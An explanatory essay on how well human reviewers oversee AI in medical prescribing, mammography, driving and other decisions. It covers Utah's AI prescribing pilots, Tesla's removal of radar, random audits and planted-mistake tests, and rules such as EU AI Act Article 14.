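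A list protects only against dangers that somebody thought of. Doctors and pharmacists reviewed Doctronic's list before launch and had several drugs removed, but flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats and can also cause fatal ones, stayed on it. The state proposed removing flecainide in May 2026, after members of its medical and pharmacy boards publicly raised concerns about several drugs, as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains.

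Strict limits can also block the right treatment. In a randomised trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues tested a computer block on prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, with an antibiotic that makes it more dangerous. Doctors gave up the combination after 57% of the alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients. Ordinary pop-up warnings cause fewer delays, but a 2006 review found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of them. A strict limit therefore suits prescriptions that are almost never right, and it needs an emergency override involving a second person.

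### Evidence the AI did not have

A reviewer who sees only what the AI saw may repeat its mistake, so a new blood test can be a better check than a second reviewer. Doctronic's AI questions the patient and looks up which prescriptions pharmacies have filled. The pharmacy record can't show that the patient's kidneys are failing or that a hospital stopped the drug last week, but a full health record might show both.

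Utah's AI office considered making Doctronic obtain a health record or arrange a free video appointment before renewing a prescription. It decided against this because some patients would lose access. By one estimate it cites, 22% of adults in Utah have no regular doctor, and failure to take prescribed drugs contributes to about 125,000 American deaths a year. The office instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records and that it note why any refuse.

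The office argued that pharmacists and telehealth doctors already renew prescriptions with as little information. That is true, but the office concedes that changes over time matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers. It also argued that the drug list already leaves out the drugs for which records matter most. This is less convincing, because the list includes treatments for high blood pressure and diabetes, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. A prescriber would want a recent blood-pressure reading before renewing a blood-pressure drug.

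The office did propose stricter conditions for some riskier drugs. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, Doctronic would need current lab results on file, and the patient would have to see a physician after about 90 days. For chlorthalidone, a diuretic that can upset the body's salt balance, the patient would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. This seems a sensible compromise because it requires new evidence where a missed change in the patient's health could do the most harm.

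### Tesla's cars without radar

Carmakers disagree about whether a self-driving system needs more than one kind of sensor. Waymo's cars combine cameras with radar and lidar. Tesla removed the forward radar from its Model 3 and Model Y in 2021 and relies on cameras.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued at the time that when a car's cameras and radar disagreed, it was unclear which to trust, and that cameras were more precise. Cameras are also cheap, and people drive mainly by sight. Radar can mistake an overhead sign for an obstacle and make a car brake for no reason.

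A disagreement between sensors is a warning. If the cameras show an empty road and the radar detects a stationary lorry, slowing down is usually safer than relying completely on either one. Radar is most useful in glare and fog, which impair cameras but hardly affect radar.

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating this weakness. Its investigation began in October 2024 with about 2.4 million Teslas and four crashes in poor visibility. By July 2026 the investigation had moved to an engineering analysis, the last step before NHTSA either closes a case or seeks a recall. The analysis covered about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 that cites the news site Electrek. Sun glare, fog or airborne dust had degraded the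 cameras' view in these crashes.

NHTSA also demanded, by 12 August, everything connected with an internal Tesla document whose title translates roughly as "radar saves us". According to 快科技, Tesla's engineers had warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras. Musk later acknowledged privately that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no satisfactory radar was available.

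Nine crashes are too few to show that Teslas crash more often than other cars in fog, and nobody has shown that radar would have prevented them. But the pattern fits a common-cause failure. Adding cameras gives little protection if glare or dust can blind them all. The human driver, who is supposed to supervise the system, is also a weak backup here because glare and fog affect human eyes too.

Radar would not solve every problem, since it can't tell whether a traffic light is red. In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation after Teslas ran red lights and changed into oncoming lanes. It covers 2.88 million cars, according to *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua (新华社). An extra sensor also doesn't help if the car misjudges what it has already detected, as happened in Tempe.

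### Recording a human answer first

Doctors can't copy an AI's diagnosis if they write down their own before seeing it. Htin suggests the same approach for judges who use software to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The judge would enter her reasoning before seeing the score, and the system would prompt her to reconcile the two if they differed.

In a 2022 study of 19 veterinary radiologists, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested whether it matters when radiologists see the AI's answer. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. They were therefore more independent, but no better at recognising when the AI was right. Answering first probably works best if someone else settles the disagreements, as arbitrators do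 in breast screening.

A person then has to do the whole job, which removes much of the time saving that made AI attractive. A hospital could limit this by requiring doctors to answer first only in high-risk cases and a random sample of the rest. Even a sample would let it compare the doctor's and the AI's separate answers with what later happened to the patient. If doctors record only a final decision made after seeing the AI's answer, nobody can work out which mistakes they would have caught alone.

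### Sending doubtful cases to a person

An AI that estimates its own reliability can help a reviewer decide where to concentrate. At a radiology conference that ended in December 2026, Manisha Bahl of Massachusetts General Hospital presented a system that labels some of its positive and negative mammogram readings as reliable. For the remaining scans, it advises radiologists to trust their own judgment.

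*Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that radiologists caught 95% of cancers with this guidance, 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% unaided. Specificity did not differ significantly. However, the test contained a far higher share of cancers than real screening does. About a third of the mammograms that unaided readers passed as normal came from women with cancer. In the English data from Kelly and colleagues, the figure for first readers was about 1 in 100, even counting cancers that appeared up to 39 months later. Bahl also said the system needed larger studies and testing on more varied groups of women.

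Doctronic's AI sends a case to a physician if it does not approve the renewal. It did this with 28% of requests in the first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Physicians judged 31% of those escalations overly cautious, or about 9 of every 100 requests. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, said the company could tune the system to approve more. This would save physicians' time, but it would also remove the human check from some cases that the AI had been right to escalate.

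As with mammograms that an AI reads alone, sending a person only the cases the AI is unsure about doesn't catch its confident mistakes, so a person has to check some of the confident cases too.

### Random audits and planted mistakes

A random audit checks some of those confident cases, but it protects few patients directly. Suppose an AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, 1 in 1,000 is harmful, and a physician reviews a random 10%. Each month's sample has a 9.5% chance of including a harmful prescription. Over a year the chance rises to 70%, but by then the AI will have issued about 12 harmful prescriptions. The physician will have seen only one or two of them, and she may not have recognised the mistake.

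An organisation can test that assumption by planting mistakes. Airports have done this for years with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, then shows the screeners whether they spotted them. A hospital could mix deliberately wrong recommendations in with the AI's real ones, and remove the wrong ones before they reach a patient. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted mistakes, her true detection rate is probably between 67% and 89%. If the AI makes a mistake in 1 of every 1,000 cases, it would take about 50,000 cases to collect 50 natural mistakes.

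Planted mistakes may also keep reviewers alert. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for hidden tools. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People reviewing an AI that is nearly always right are also searching for something rare.

Planted mistakes make reviewers spend time on imaginary patients, and reviewers may start to reject good recommendations because they suspect a trick. The results are also misleading if the planted mistakes are easier to spot than real ones. British mammogram readers already take regular tests on difficult cases with known answers, through a scheme called PERFORMS, but they know they are being tested. A hidden test during ordinary work would better measure whether they still look carefully after an AI has passed a scan.

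### How many good results are enough?

Utah's acne pilot, which began in October 2026, withdraws human review in stages. Physicians stop approving prescriptions in advance after 100 patients and stop reviewing every case after 500. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight, according to ABC News. To move to the next stage, Nolla Health needs written approval from the state, 95% agreement with physicians, and no serious adverse events.

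The first stage is a good test for common faults. If the AI really agreed with physicians on only 90% of cases, it would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95% agreement over 100 patients. It is a poor test for rare faults. If a share *e* of prescriptions are harmful, the chance that *n* cases include at least one is:

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

The table applies this to Nolla's two limits and to the 1,250 patients whose cases physicians are due to review in Doctronic's pilot, a figure from Stanford Health Policy.

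| True rate of harmful errors | 100 cases | 500 cases | 1,250 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | 71% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 12% |

If 1 in 1,000 prescriptions were harmful, Nolla would have about a 90% chance of getting through 100 patients without a harmful one, and a 61% chance of getting through 500. It would need about 3,000 patients for a 95% chance of at least one harmful prescription.

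Nolla has some good answers to this. Its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). If physicians had checked all of those cases and found no harmful errors, and the cases resembled real patients, the true rate of such errors would probably be below 0.03%. The AI also sends severe cases to a doctor and prescribes only treatments that patients put on their skin (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*), so a wrong prescription will rarely do lasting damage.

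Doctronic renews blood thinners, so it needs better evidence. Its first results show how little an agreement rate can prove. Physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended, Fierce Healthcare reports. In the other cases they asked for more information, and a second physician then reviewed the renewal. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. But if one physician's approval is enough, a second opinion can only raise the rate. A cautious safety test would treat any objection as a possible error until someone had investigated it.

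Both physicians also judged the renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about dizziness, both might approve a drug that was making the patient faint. The reviewers were Doctronic's own, though the state has since begun an independent review.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, made a similar objection in a letter to Utah's medical board, arguing that agreement rates alone do not show that the AI is safe to work independently. It asked for independent evidence on whether the system misses important problems, and for a way to report near misses.

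The published accounts of Doctronic's later stages also conflict. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing told the medical board that in the second phase clinicians would review prescriptions soon after the AI issued them, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check only 10%. According to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians must verify the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the AI can act alone. Counting by drug class is a better rule than counting patients overall, because hundreds of good renewals for cholesterol pills are little evidence that the AI can safely renew blood thinners.

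The count should also restart, at least in part, when the AI changes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical devices get certain updates approved in advance if they specify how they will test them. A clinic could likewise test each major update by returning to full review for a few weeks afterward.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act's high-risk category includes many medical devices and software that triages emergency patients. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, overrule it and stop the system. Developers must also help them stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

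These requirements are better than asking only for a signature at the end of a form. A system that doesn't let a nurse change a score she disagrees with would not meet them. But awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, since the doctors in Pakistan had taken a 20-hour course on evaluating AI and still did worse when its advice was wrong. *Human oversight of AI systems*, by lawyers at In Principle, points out that developers also have some discretion, because certain safeguards are necessary only "where appropriate".

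The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. Under paragraph 5 of *Article 14*, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The word "separately" comes close to requiring independence. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, there are exceptions for law enforcement and border control where EU or national law treats the double check as disproportionate, although a false match in these areas could lead to a wrongful arrest.

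Two separate checks may still fail together. Software that searches a million faces returns the one most like the suspect's, so if the match is wrong, both checkers will be looking at an unusually convincing lookalike. They would do better to look for different evidence, such as proof of where the matched person was on the day of the crime.

The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for its rules on high-risk uses such as biometric identification and emergency triage, and August 2027 for those on AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to move the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. As of early December 2026, neither set of rules applies yet.

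### England's rule of two human readers

The NHS Breast Screening Programme has a much simpler rule: two people must read each mammogram. Kelly and colleagues note that an AI could not replace one of the readers in routine screening unless the programme changed its guidelines and its software. At the time of their study, the national computer system could not automatically record an AI's result. It also required a reason for each recall, which the AI did not give.

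The rule requires a second human judgment but not an independent one. In four of the five services that Kelly and colleagues studied, the second reader could see the first reader's opinion, which the rule allows. The rule does not allow an AI to replace the second reader outside a trial, even though the AI was the more independent check.

There is still a good case for keeping the rule for now. Two readers can't both develop the same badly set threshold overnight, and the EDITH trial should give much better evidence of what the programme would lose. If the results are good, the programme could replace the rule with a standard for the pair. It might specify what share of cancers any two readers, human or AI, must catch together and how many false alarms they may raise.

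### American rules on diagnosis, prescribing and insurance

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 14, so the requirements depend on the kind of decision. The FDA regulates software that diagnoses disease, mainly by judging whether each product is safe and effective. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that only advises doctors if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations, but nobody has to show that they do. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for this exemption.

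American mammography rules are among the few that require clinics to measure errors. A qualified physician must interpret each mammogram, and clinics must follow up positive results and compare them with biopsy results. This reveals a physician's false alarms much more reliably than missed cancers, because women whose mammograms look normal don't have biopsies.

States normally allow only licensed professionals to prescribe. Utah has waived this restriction for its pilots, and Arizona, Delaware and Texas also have programmes that can relax rules for new technology, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in an April letter that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only afterwards. The state has since set up a joint working group, and officials told KSL that board members had helped to develop the acne pilot.

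Utah has also tightened its rules on liability. Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state asked the company to remove the malpractice waiver and exempt renewals from the cap. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm its AI causes and provides for outside auditors vetted by the state. Liability gives a company a reason to look for mistakes that no regulator has listed, but it works poorly for harms that patients never discover.

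A California law in force since 2025 lets only a physician or another qualified health professional deny insurance coverage for care as medically unnecessary. Any AI the insurer uses must take account of the individual patient's circumstances. Private insurers that provide Medicare coverage face similar federal rules. Rejecting claims in 1.2 seconds each would be hard for a doctor to defend under either set of rules, but neither sets a minimum review time or requires insurers to test how many wrong denials their doctors catch.

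None of these European, English or American rules requires anyone to measure how often an AI and its human checker miss the same case. The EU's rule on biometric matches comes closest to requiring independent checks. The Utah pilots come closest to a useful measurement, but they measure how often the AI and the physician agree, which includes cases where both make the same mistake.

### Can a mandatory reviewer give false comfort?

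Htin argues that laws like Article 14 require a person to be present but don't ensure that the person can do the job. One of his examples is Sriwijaya Air flight 182, which crashed in Indonesia in 2021. Its automatic throttle malfunctioned, and for several minutes the pilots did not notice what the engine readings showed. When the autopilot switched itself off, they could not regain control. Htin also points out that if a hospital buys an AI because it detects patterns no human can see, a doctor can't confirm its findings by looking at the same scan.

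The person may then serve mainly to take the blame. After the crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged Uber's operator with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, reviewed 41 policies that called for human oversight. He concluded in 2022 that people often can't perform the oversight these policies expect, and that promising it makes flawed algorithms seem acceptable.

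One reply is that a weak check is still better than none. In the earlier invented example, a reviewer who deferred heavily to the AI still caught about a quarter of the cancers it missed. This is a good argument if nothing else changes, but it fails if a hospital relies on the reviewer to catch mistakes and therefore buys a worse AI or drops another safeguard.

A human reviewer can also do things that have little to do with spotting errors, such as listening to a patient who says the record is wrong or explaining a decision to a court. The EU's ban on fully automated rulings in content-moderation appeals partly serves these purposes. If lawmakers dropped the requirement for human review because many reviewers are ineffective, companies could dismiss the effective ones too.

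Htin would keep human oversight but make organisations legally responsible for designing it properly, for example by showing reviewers when a case is unlike the AI's training data and training them on cases where the AI fails. Green would go further and require government agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they rely on it.

Green's condition would be practical for many of these decisions. A hospital or insurer could plant known mistakes, report what share its reviewers caught and how many correct decisions they wrongly changed, and repeat the test after each major update. Small clinics would struggle to produce enough realistic cases, but a regulator could supply a shared set and replace it regularly so that developers and reviewers didn't learn the answers. A reviewer who caught almost none of the mistakes would not count as a safeguard, and the organisation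 would have to give her better evidence and more time, or protect patients in some other way.
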